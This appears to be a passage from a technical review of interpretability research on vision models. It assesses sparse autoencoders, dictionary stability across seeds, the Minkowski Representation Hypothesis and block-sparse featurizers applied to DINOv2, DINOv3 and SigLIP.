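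*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on DINOv3's activations for ImageNet photographs recovered the labelled categories of ADE20K better than older methods on almost all measures. A DINOv3 dictionary therefore contains concepts for object categories as well as for boundaries, and a segmentation probe could use both. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) compares DINOv2 and DINOv3 dictionaries by matching each DINOv2 feature to its closest DINOv3 feature. For dictionaries of ordinary activations, low similarity could arise simply because the two models have different coordinates.

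The evidence on SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, concerns whole models. *RADIO1D* (2026) describes DINOv3 as strong on tasks that need an answer for every patch but weak at reading text in images, and SigLIP 2 as strong at matching images to text. It also finds three SigLIP 2 tokens, in the same positions in every image, that seem to summarise the whole picture, much as DINOv2's register tokens do. This division, like that of the register-only concepts, is between kinds of token rather than between tasks.

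The study closest to a repetition of the task analysis is *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026), which used CLIP and sorted concepts by whether they depend on a patch or on its surroundings. Ro, Choi and Kim cropped each photograph twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, so that most patches appear in both crops with the same pixels but slightly different surroundings. A concept scores low if its activation stays on the same patches and high if it moves to others. They then removed either the low-scoring or the high-scoring concepts and measured the effect with linear probes for classification, segmentation and depth.

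Ro and colleagues conclude that low-scoring concepts mainly carry fine spatial detail, while high-scoring ones carry the structure of the scene and information about the whole image. Their grouping doesn't use the probes, so unlike a task's top 100 concepts, it can't produce a division between tasks merely by selection. But it can't show that each task has its own concepts, because segmentation and depth, for instance, both need spatial detail and could rely on the same low-scoring concepts.

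### Transfer between tasks and probes for 3D

Older work grouped visual tasks without using concepts. Taskonomy (2018) trained a network for each of many tasks and grouped the tasks by how well features learned for one task transferred to another. Mahner and colleagues used 25 of these networks, which share an architecture and training data and differ only in the task. They compared four groups of tasks: semantic (classifying objects and scenes), 3D, geometric and 2D. The semantic networks had the most universal dimensions, followed by the 3D, geometric and 2D networks.

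The separation of semantic tasks from 3D ones broadly agrees with the finding that classification and depth use different concepts in DINOv2. But good transfer doesn't require shared concepts. The direction a surface faces can be calculated from the depth of its points, so features for one task should transfer well to the other, yet linear probes for the two tasks on a frozen model could still use different atoms. As with the network that Dobs and colleagues lesioned, any division here could also result directly from training on the tasks.

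Other studies score whole models on how well they capture 3D structure. Fel and colleagues cite El Banani and colleagues (2024) among the studies that found DINOv2 surprisingly good at depth-related tasks. This finding and the weak link that Danier and colleagues found between depth cues and ImageNet accuracy are both compatible with separate concepts for depth and classification, but also with a model that uses the same concepts for both tasks in different proportions.

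### What the training objective changes

The differences between DINOv2 and SigLIP look like effects of their training objectives, but the models also differ in training data, so comparing three models can't establish the cause. Mahner and colleagues made more controlled comparisons of universality.

| What differs between the models | Number of models | Result | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
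| The task each network learned (Taskonomy) | 23 | Semantic tasks most universal | below 0.001 |
| Contrastive or other label-free objectives | 10 | Contrastive higher | 0.065 |
| Learning from images alone, from captions, or from both | 9 | Captions alone lowest | 0.43 |

Contrastive objectives train a model to give two versions of an image similar vectors. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. This fairly summarises the significance tests, but with nine or ten models only a very large difference would be significant. In the comparison involving captions, they estimate that the objective explains 38% of the variation, which is hard to call small.

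For DINOv2, the best evidence is still the masked-patch experiment by Oquab and colleagues, but it doesn't show whether a training objective creates separate concepts for a task. Testing this would require models with the same architecture and data but different objectives, a dictionary for each model, and the same three probes on all of them. The nine models in the caption comparison would be a good place to start because they already share their training data.

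### Why dictionaries change from run to run

Thasarathan and colleagues also compared their shared concepts with those of ordinary autoencoders trained on one model at a time. Only 26% of the DINOv2 concepts had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, compared with 23% for SigLIP and 38% for the supervised transformer. They take this to suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But two ordinary autoencoders trained on the same model also learn partly different concepts, so some of the mismatch would occur even without joint training.

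Suppose the tokens in a two-dimensional representation space point in directions ranging from 30° to 60°. Atoms at 30° and 60° can rebuild every token as a sum with non-negative weights, but so can atoms at 20° and 70°, or at 0° and 90°. All three pairs have zero error, so the pair that training finds depends on its random starting point. The convex-hull rule removes this dependence, because no atom can point outside the range and only the pair at its two ends can rebuild every token.

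In the *Archetypal SAE* paper, Fel and colleagues measured the stability of each kind of dictionary by training it four times on DINOv2 with different random seeds. They matched the atoms of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the matching with the highest average cosine similarity, and reported that average.

| Method, with 2,000 concepts | Stability | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder that keeps the largest activations (TopK) | 0.54 | 89.5% |
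| Autoencoder with a penalty on total activation | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| Convex matrix factorisation, an older method | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.93 | 89.3% |

The TopK average of 0.54 doesn't by itself show how many concepts survive a new run. They take it to mean that roughly half survive and the other half are new, but the average would be the same if every atom moved by 57°, in which case no concept would survive intact.

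The archetypal figure is high, but part of it may come from the set-up. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at one of the fixed centroids, so two runs that share centroids also start from the same dictionary. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, cites a study by Brzozowski and Chung that traced the stability of archetypal autoencoders to their initialisation and to the way stability is measured. The crowding of the atoms also raises the figure. With a stable rank of 5.9, even randomly paired atoms from two archetypal dictionaries could have an average similarity of up to 0.17, compared with less than 0.01 for TopK. Retraining the 32,000-atom dictionary with new centroids would show whether each task's top concepts stay the same.

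### Whether matched concepts do the same thing

Two atoms can point in nearly the same direction and still activate on different tokens. Li therefore tested whether removing matched concepts changed the model's output in similar ways. He trained five ordinary autoencoders for each of three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size (two on DINOv2 and one on SigLIP). He removed a concept, ran the rest of the model and recorded the change in its output, then did the same with the matched concept from another autoencoder. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first.

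Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the combination. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used dictionaries with random directions. The passes are therefore not due to chance, but in the combinations with the lowest pass rates, a concept's effect rarely carries over to another training run.

Li also found a cheaper test that predicted the outcome with at most 1.3% errors on the first set of scoring images. It compares what the two concepts add to the tokens at the layer where he removed them, and its error is

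1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of the atoms, ρ measures how well their activations agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If r is 1 and both c and ρ are 0.9, the error is 0.38, so the pair fails the limit of 0.25 even though it looks well matched. At the archetypal dictionary's average similarity of 0.93, a pair of equally strong concepts would pass only if ρ were at least 0.94. High stability of the atoms is therefore not enough to guarantee that an ablation would give the same result with a new dictionary.

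These percentages may not apply to the main DINOv2 dictionary. Li trained on only 4,000 images, and his autoencoders had many more active concepts per token, averaging as many as 552, compared with eight in the main dictionary. He also cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that groups of directions reproduce across runs even where single concepts do not. If that holds here, it would be safer to report the subspace that a task's top 100 atoms span than the list of atoms.

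### Dictionary size, sparsity and the number of concepts per task

The number of concepts that a task uses depends on how finely the dictionary divides the activations. If a task relies equally on 100 concepts and a larger dictionary splits each into four narrower ones, the task then uses 400 concepts, although the model and probe are unchanged. Classification would still use more concepts than segmentation or depth if every part of the space split equally. But the split is probably uneven, and it could raise the count for classification more because the dictionary comes from ImageNet photographs.

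Some evidence suggests that larger dictionaries fit a classifier better. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues measured how well each class's weight vector in a supervised vision transformer aligned with its closest dictionary atom, then averaged the results across classes. With the relaxed archetypal method at its loosest setting, the average rose from 0.15 with 512 atoms to 0.29 with 2,000 and 0.50 with 32,000. A larger dictionary is therefore more likely to contain a single concept for a class that a smaller one would represent with several general concepts. Classification would then use fewer concepts per class but more in total.

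The measured overlap between tasks also depends on the sparsity limit. With about eight active concepts per token, the autoencoder may merge the edge of a bed with the bed's distance from the camera, and segmentation and depth would then appear to share a concept. With a limit of 32, it could represent the two separately, which would reduce the overlap. A higher limit also lets in weak concepts, which adds to every task's count.

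Fixed cutoffs make comparisons even harder, since the top 100 concepts are 5% of a dictionary of 2,000 but only 0.3% of one with 32,000. Standard quality measures don't help much in choosing the right dictionary. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer. They then had a language model guess each concept's meaning and predict where that concept would activate. The accuracy of these predictions, which they checked in a user study, did not correlate with standard measures such as reconstruction and coherence, and those measures did not correlate with one another.

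The practical solution is to repeat the task analysis with several dictionary sizes, sparsity limits and random seeds, and to trust only the results that stay the same. The easiest result to check this way would be the ranking of tasks by how many concepts they use, with classification using the most and depth estimation the fewest.

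## Whether concepts are directions or regions

Repeating the task analysis with other dictionaries would still assume that each concept is a single direction. The importance score multiplies one amount by one alignment, and every dot on the maps is one vector. Two recent proposals drop this assumption. Fel and colleagues propose that concepts are bounded regions with landmark points at their corners. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, look for concepts that each fill several dimensions. Either proposal would change what it means for a task to "use" a concept.

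### The tokens of a single image

The first proposal came from examining tokens without a dictionary. Fel and colleagues ran a PCA on the patch tokens of one image and coloured each patch by mapping its first three components to red, green and blue. The colours change smoothly across the image, and the sharper changes often follow the outlines of objects. When they used the same PCA axes for five photographs of snow leopards, the leopards' tokens lined up across the photographs.

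Neighbouring patches have neighbouring positions, so position alone might explain the smoothness. To test this, Fel and colleagues trained a linear decoder at each layer to predict each token's position in the grid. The decoders were nearly perfect up to layer 8. After that, accuracy fell sharply and the subspace that carries position shrank to about two dimensions. In real images, position appeared mostly around the third to fifth principal components. Removing the position directions left the coloured maps much the same.

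Linearly decodable position information is therefore probably not the main cause of the smoothness. The smoothness is still weak evidence for any particular geometry, because neighbouring patches usually show the same object and attention mixes information between them.

Fel and colleagues suggest that each token is a mixture of a few landmark points, which they call archetypes. They think this structure may come from DINOv2's training, where the image-level and patch-level objectives each compare tokens with 128,000 prototypes. However, a small non-linear network transforms each token before that comparison, so a mixture of prototypes need not be a mixture of points in the representation space.

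### The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis

Attention provides a more direct argument. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes positive weights α that add up to 1 and uses them to average a set of value vectors, one for each token in the image:

y = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ.

The head's output therefore lies in one region, the convex hull of its value vectors. The layer then multiplies each head's output by a matrix, which moves the region's corners but keeps the weights, and adds the results. The set of all sums of one point from each region is called the Minkowski sum of the regions, written ⊕.

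The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis extends this picture to a whole layer. It assumes a long list of archetypes, divided into m groups called tiles. The region Pᵢ is the convex hull of the archetypes in tile i. The hypothesis holds if:

1. **The activations form a Minkowski sum.** The set of activations is P₁ ⊕ P₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Pₘ.
2. **Each activation mixes archetypes from a few tiles.** Every activation is x = Σ zᵢAᵢ, where Aᵢ stacks the archetypes of tile i and the entries of zᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. The sum runs over the active tiles, which are far fewer than m.

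The ICLR version has a third condition, which requires the co-activation table ZᵀZ to show blocks matching the tiles. The revised version of May 2026 drops this condition and treats the blocks as a consequence of the tiles, although its discussion of the evidence still mentions a "criterion (iii)".

In an invented example, two heads have value vectors in a plane. Head 1's are rabbit (0, 0), fox (4, 0) and cat (0, 4), and head 2's are near (0, 0) and far (2, 2). If head 1 gives the animals weights of ½, ¼ and ¼, its output is (1, 1). If head 2 weights near and far equally, its output is also (1, 1), and the token is the sum of the two outputs, (2, 2). Head 1's possible outputs fill a triangle, head 2's fill a line segment, and their sums fill a pentagon with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (6, 2), (2, 6) and (0, 4).

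The proof covers one attention step with fixed value vectors, which leaves three gaps between it and the hypothesis:

- Value vectors come from the tokens of the image itself, so the corners move from image to image, whereas the hypothesis needs one list of archetypes for the whole layer.
- Every head contributes to every token, so attention doesn't explain why only a few tiles would be active.
- Each layer also contains a non-linear network, which can bend a convex region into another shape.

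Attention makes regions of this kind plausible, but it doesn't guarantee them in the last layer, where the probes read.

### Three pieces of evidence

Fel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on last-layer tokens from ImageNet's validation images.

One experiment compared straight lines between pairs of tokens with the shortest paths through a graph that links each token to its nearest neighbours. The straight lines soon moved away from the real tokens, while the graph paths stayed close to them. The result for the graph paths was almost guaranteed, because each step begins and ends at a real token.

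The first half is hard to reconcile with the definition. A Minkowski sum of convex regions is convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. In the example, the midpoint between (0, 0) and (6, 2) is (3, 1), which is inside the pentagon. Fel and colleagues explain the bent paths as walks along the faces of the regions, and they allow for a union of many Minkowski sums, one for each set of active tiles. Such a union can have gaps, which fits the result, but this is a looser claim than the first condition, and almost any curved cloud of points would produce the same measurements.

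Archetypal analysis, an older method, approximates each data point as a weighted average of a few archetypes, which are themselves weighted averages of data points. It corresponds to the hypothesis with a single tile. With about 10 archetypes per image, it reconstructed the tokens at least as well as a sparse autoencoder, despite its stricter constraints.

The comparison favours archetypal analysis because the method fits new archetypes to every image, while a sparse autoencoder normally uses one dictionary for all images. The ten archetypes for each image contain 7,680 numbers, all fitted to that image's 261 tokens. After 3,200 images, the method has used as many archetypes as the main study's dictionary has atoms. A fairer test would fit one set of archetypes to many images and then use them to reconstruct held-out images.

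Good reconstruction is also weak evidence for convexity. Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions, and a nine-component PCA fitted to the same image always reconstructs the tokens at least as well. The result therefore shows mainly that the tokens of one image lie close to a low-dimensional space. The gap between the two methods' errors would measure how much the convexity rule worsens reconstruction, and a very small gap would support convex regions.

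Archetypal analysis also does not test whether regions combine by addition. The pentagon in the example is the sum of a triangle and a segment, but a single tile with five archetypes would describe it just as well.

In the third test, Fel and colleagues clustered the archetypes by how often they were active together, and the co-activation table showed bright blocks. Sorting a table by its clusters tends to produce blocks, so the result needs a comparison with a shuffled table sorted the same way. The blocks could also reflect the contents of a photograph, since the tokens on a rabbit would share one set of archetypes and those on the grass another. The autoencoder's own codes showed no such blocks, which suggests the pattern depends partly on the method.

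Fel and colleagues call their evidence "preliminary" and note that several other geometries could produce the same patterns. They present their hypothesis as a testable refinement of the Linear Representation Hypothesis, and their evidence comes only from DINOv2-B.

### Why one layer can't reveal the parts

Even if the hypothesis is true, a researcher who sees only the final activations can't in general work out which regions produced them, because different parts can add up to the same total. In the example, a token at (2, 2) could represent a far rabbit, or a near animal halfway between a fox and a cat.

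The regions are ambiguous too, because different sets of regions can have the same Minkowski sum. A rectangle is the sum of a horizontal segment and a vertical one, but replacing the horizontal segment with two shorter ones of the same total length gives the same rectangle. Fel and colleagues argue more generally that the reach of a Minkowski sum in any direction is the total of its parts' reaches, and a total can be divided in many ways. Their proof wrongly treats almost any division as valid. A triangle, for example, can only be the sum of smaller copies of itself. But there are infinitely many ways to choose those copies, so the regions are still ambiguous.

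An archetype's importance score is meaningful only relative to the scores of the others in its tile. Suppose we shift every animal archetype by (1, 0) and both distance archetypes by (−1, 0). The tokens don't move, because the shifts cancel. But for a probe with weights (1, 0), the fox archetype's alignment rises from 4 to 5 and the far archetype's falls from 2 to 1. Deleting an archetype also requires increasing the weights of others, because the weights must add up to 1.

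Under this hypothesis, probes for different tasks, such as depth estimation and classification, might read different tiles or different corners of the same tile. Researchers would need information from inside the model to tell which. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers, and a natural first step would be to record what each head adds to a token.

### Block-Sparse Featurizers

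The second proposal comes with a method for finding the larger units, called a block-sparse featurizer. Fel, Kowal and Byun describe it in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), a Goodfire post based on the paper *Structuring Sparsity*. Like a sparse autoencoder, the featurizer rebuilds each activation from a few learned parts, but each part is a block of several directions that is kept or discarded as a whole.

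Suppose a block has two directions and a token's code for it is (3, 4). The block's strength is the length of that vector, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The featurizer keeps the k strongest blocks and sets the rest to zero. A code of (4, 3) has the same strength, so the concept is equally present, but its different position within the block indicates a different variety of the concept. The codes can be negative, so one block could cover both white and black shirts, for which the autoencoder needed two opposite atoms.

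| | Sparse autoencoder | Minkowski hypothesis | Block-sparse featurizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One direction | Bounded region with archetypes at its corners | Subspace of several dimensions |
| What a token's code records | An amount | Weights that add up to 1 within each active tile | A strength and a position |
| Limit on activity | Few atoms | Few tiles | Few blocks |

A block-sparse featurizer finds the subspace that a region lies in, but not the region's corners or edges. It has a better chance of recovering the individual parts, because it relies on different tokens containing different combinations of concepts. In a test on artificial data made by adding points from circles, spheres, tori and similar shapes, the three versions of the method recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each part, compared with 53% for an ordinary autoencoder. The researchers built the data to match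 the method's assumptions, so the test shows that the method works when those assumptions hold.

For real activations, the researchers trained 288 featurizers on the last layer of DINOv3, varying the block size, the number of blocks and how many could be active. They also measured how accurate a reconstruction must be for a frozen probe to keep performing well. Classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until the reconstructed variance fell to about 80%, but depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. The DINOv2 dictionary in the main study reconstructs a little over 88%. The two studies used different models, and the DINOv3 test degraded the features by rounding them, but the comparison suggests that the dictionary is most likely to miss concepts used for depth estimation.

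Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so the comparison between featurizers used description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation at a fixed accuracy. Identifying which blocks or directions are active takes the most bits. Picking 8 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 89 bits, while picking 32 single directions out of 32,768, the same number of directions in total, takes about 362. Larger blocks also need more bits for coordinates, because each active block has more of them. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, shorter than single directions did at every dictionary size. The best block size shrank as the dictionary grew, so it isn't purely a property of DINOv3.

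### Are most concepts multidimensional?

The post claims that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions. Its evidence is the stable rank of the blocks, the same rough count of directions used to describe how crowded the dictionaries were. The average stable rank levelled off near three, even for blocks that could hold 16 dimensions, and Fel, Kowal and Byun add that blocks rarely exceed four. If few blocks exceed four, the average can be near three only if most have a stable rank above one, so the claim follows from the measurements if each block is one concept.

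That condition is the weak point, for two reasons. The featurizer reconstructs better when it fills its blocks, so it may put three separate concepts that often occur together into one block. Small amounts of noise also raise the stable rank. For example, a block with a variance of 1 along its main direction and 0.1 along each of 15 others has a stable rank of 2.5, although one direction dominates.

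The best evidence that a block can hold one continuous concept comes from two cases in which researchers controlled the images. Earlier work on InceptionV1, an older image classifier, had found separate neurons and autoencoder features for curves at different angles. In one of the two cases, a single block covered every angle. Three wave-like patterns, which repeat once, twice and three times per full turn of the curve, explained 89% of the block's variance. The separate curve detectors therefore appear to be parts of one feature.

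For DINOv3, the researchers rendered 12 objects under a simulated sun that moved around and above them. One block varied with the amount of sunlight and another with the amount of cast shadow, whatever the object. The researchers chose these blocks from the dictionary because they varied with the lighting, so testing them on new objects would be stricter. Even so, this method identifies a shadow concept more cleanly than the median blur in the DINOv2 study, because only the light changes.

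*Structuring Sparsity* describes its model of activations as "not the last word" and predicts that the method will suit language and video less well. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares the two kinds of featurizer on models that control robots. It likewise points out that several autoencoder features can jointly represent a multidimensional concept, but the autoencoder has no way of grouping them. The study also trained its ordinary autoencoders on much more data than before. This matters because a weak baseline would make the new method look better than it is.

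### What happens to a task's concepts

If autoencoders cut continuous features into slices, a cluster of atoms that one task uses may be a single feature. Suppose a feature is a ring in a plane and the autoencoder covers it with 36 atoms, 10 degrees apart and equally active. Two tasks each have a probe with one output, and the weights of one probe point towards 0 degrees and those of the other towards 90 degrees. We can list the five highest-scoring atoms for each task and measure how similar they are.

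| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Atoms in both top fives | 0 |
| Average cosine similarity within a task's top five | 0.93 |
| Average cosine similarity between the two top fives | 0 |
| Features involved | 1 |

These tasks would look specialised by the measures in the DINOv2 study, because they share no concepts and each task's concepts are close together. But both tasks use different parts of the same feature, and removing the whole feature would harm both. High similarity within a task can therefore mean that the task has its own region, or only that it uses one part of a feature that other tasks also use.

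The segmentation concepts formed an arc on the PCA map, so they might be slices of a single border feature that varies with, for example, the angle of the edge. Researchers could test this by rotating a drawn edge and recording which of the top 50 concepts fire at each angle. If the activity passes smoothly from one concept to the next, the 50 concepts probably represent far fewer features.

Counting blocks instead of atoms would change how much of the dictionary each task appears to use, but not in a predictable direction. Single blocks were better than single atoms at detecting ImageNet classes, so classification might need fewer concepts as well. The importance score would have to measure how much a block's contribution varies as well as its average. For example, if a block's coordinate is +1 in half of the tokens and −1 in the other half, and its alignment with an output is 3, its average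 contribution is zero, although it moves the output by 6 between the two halves.
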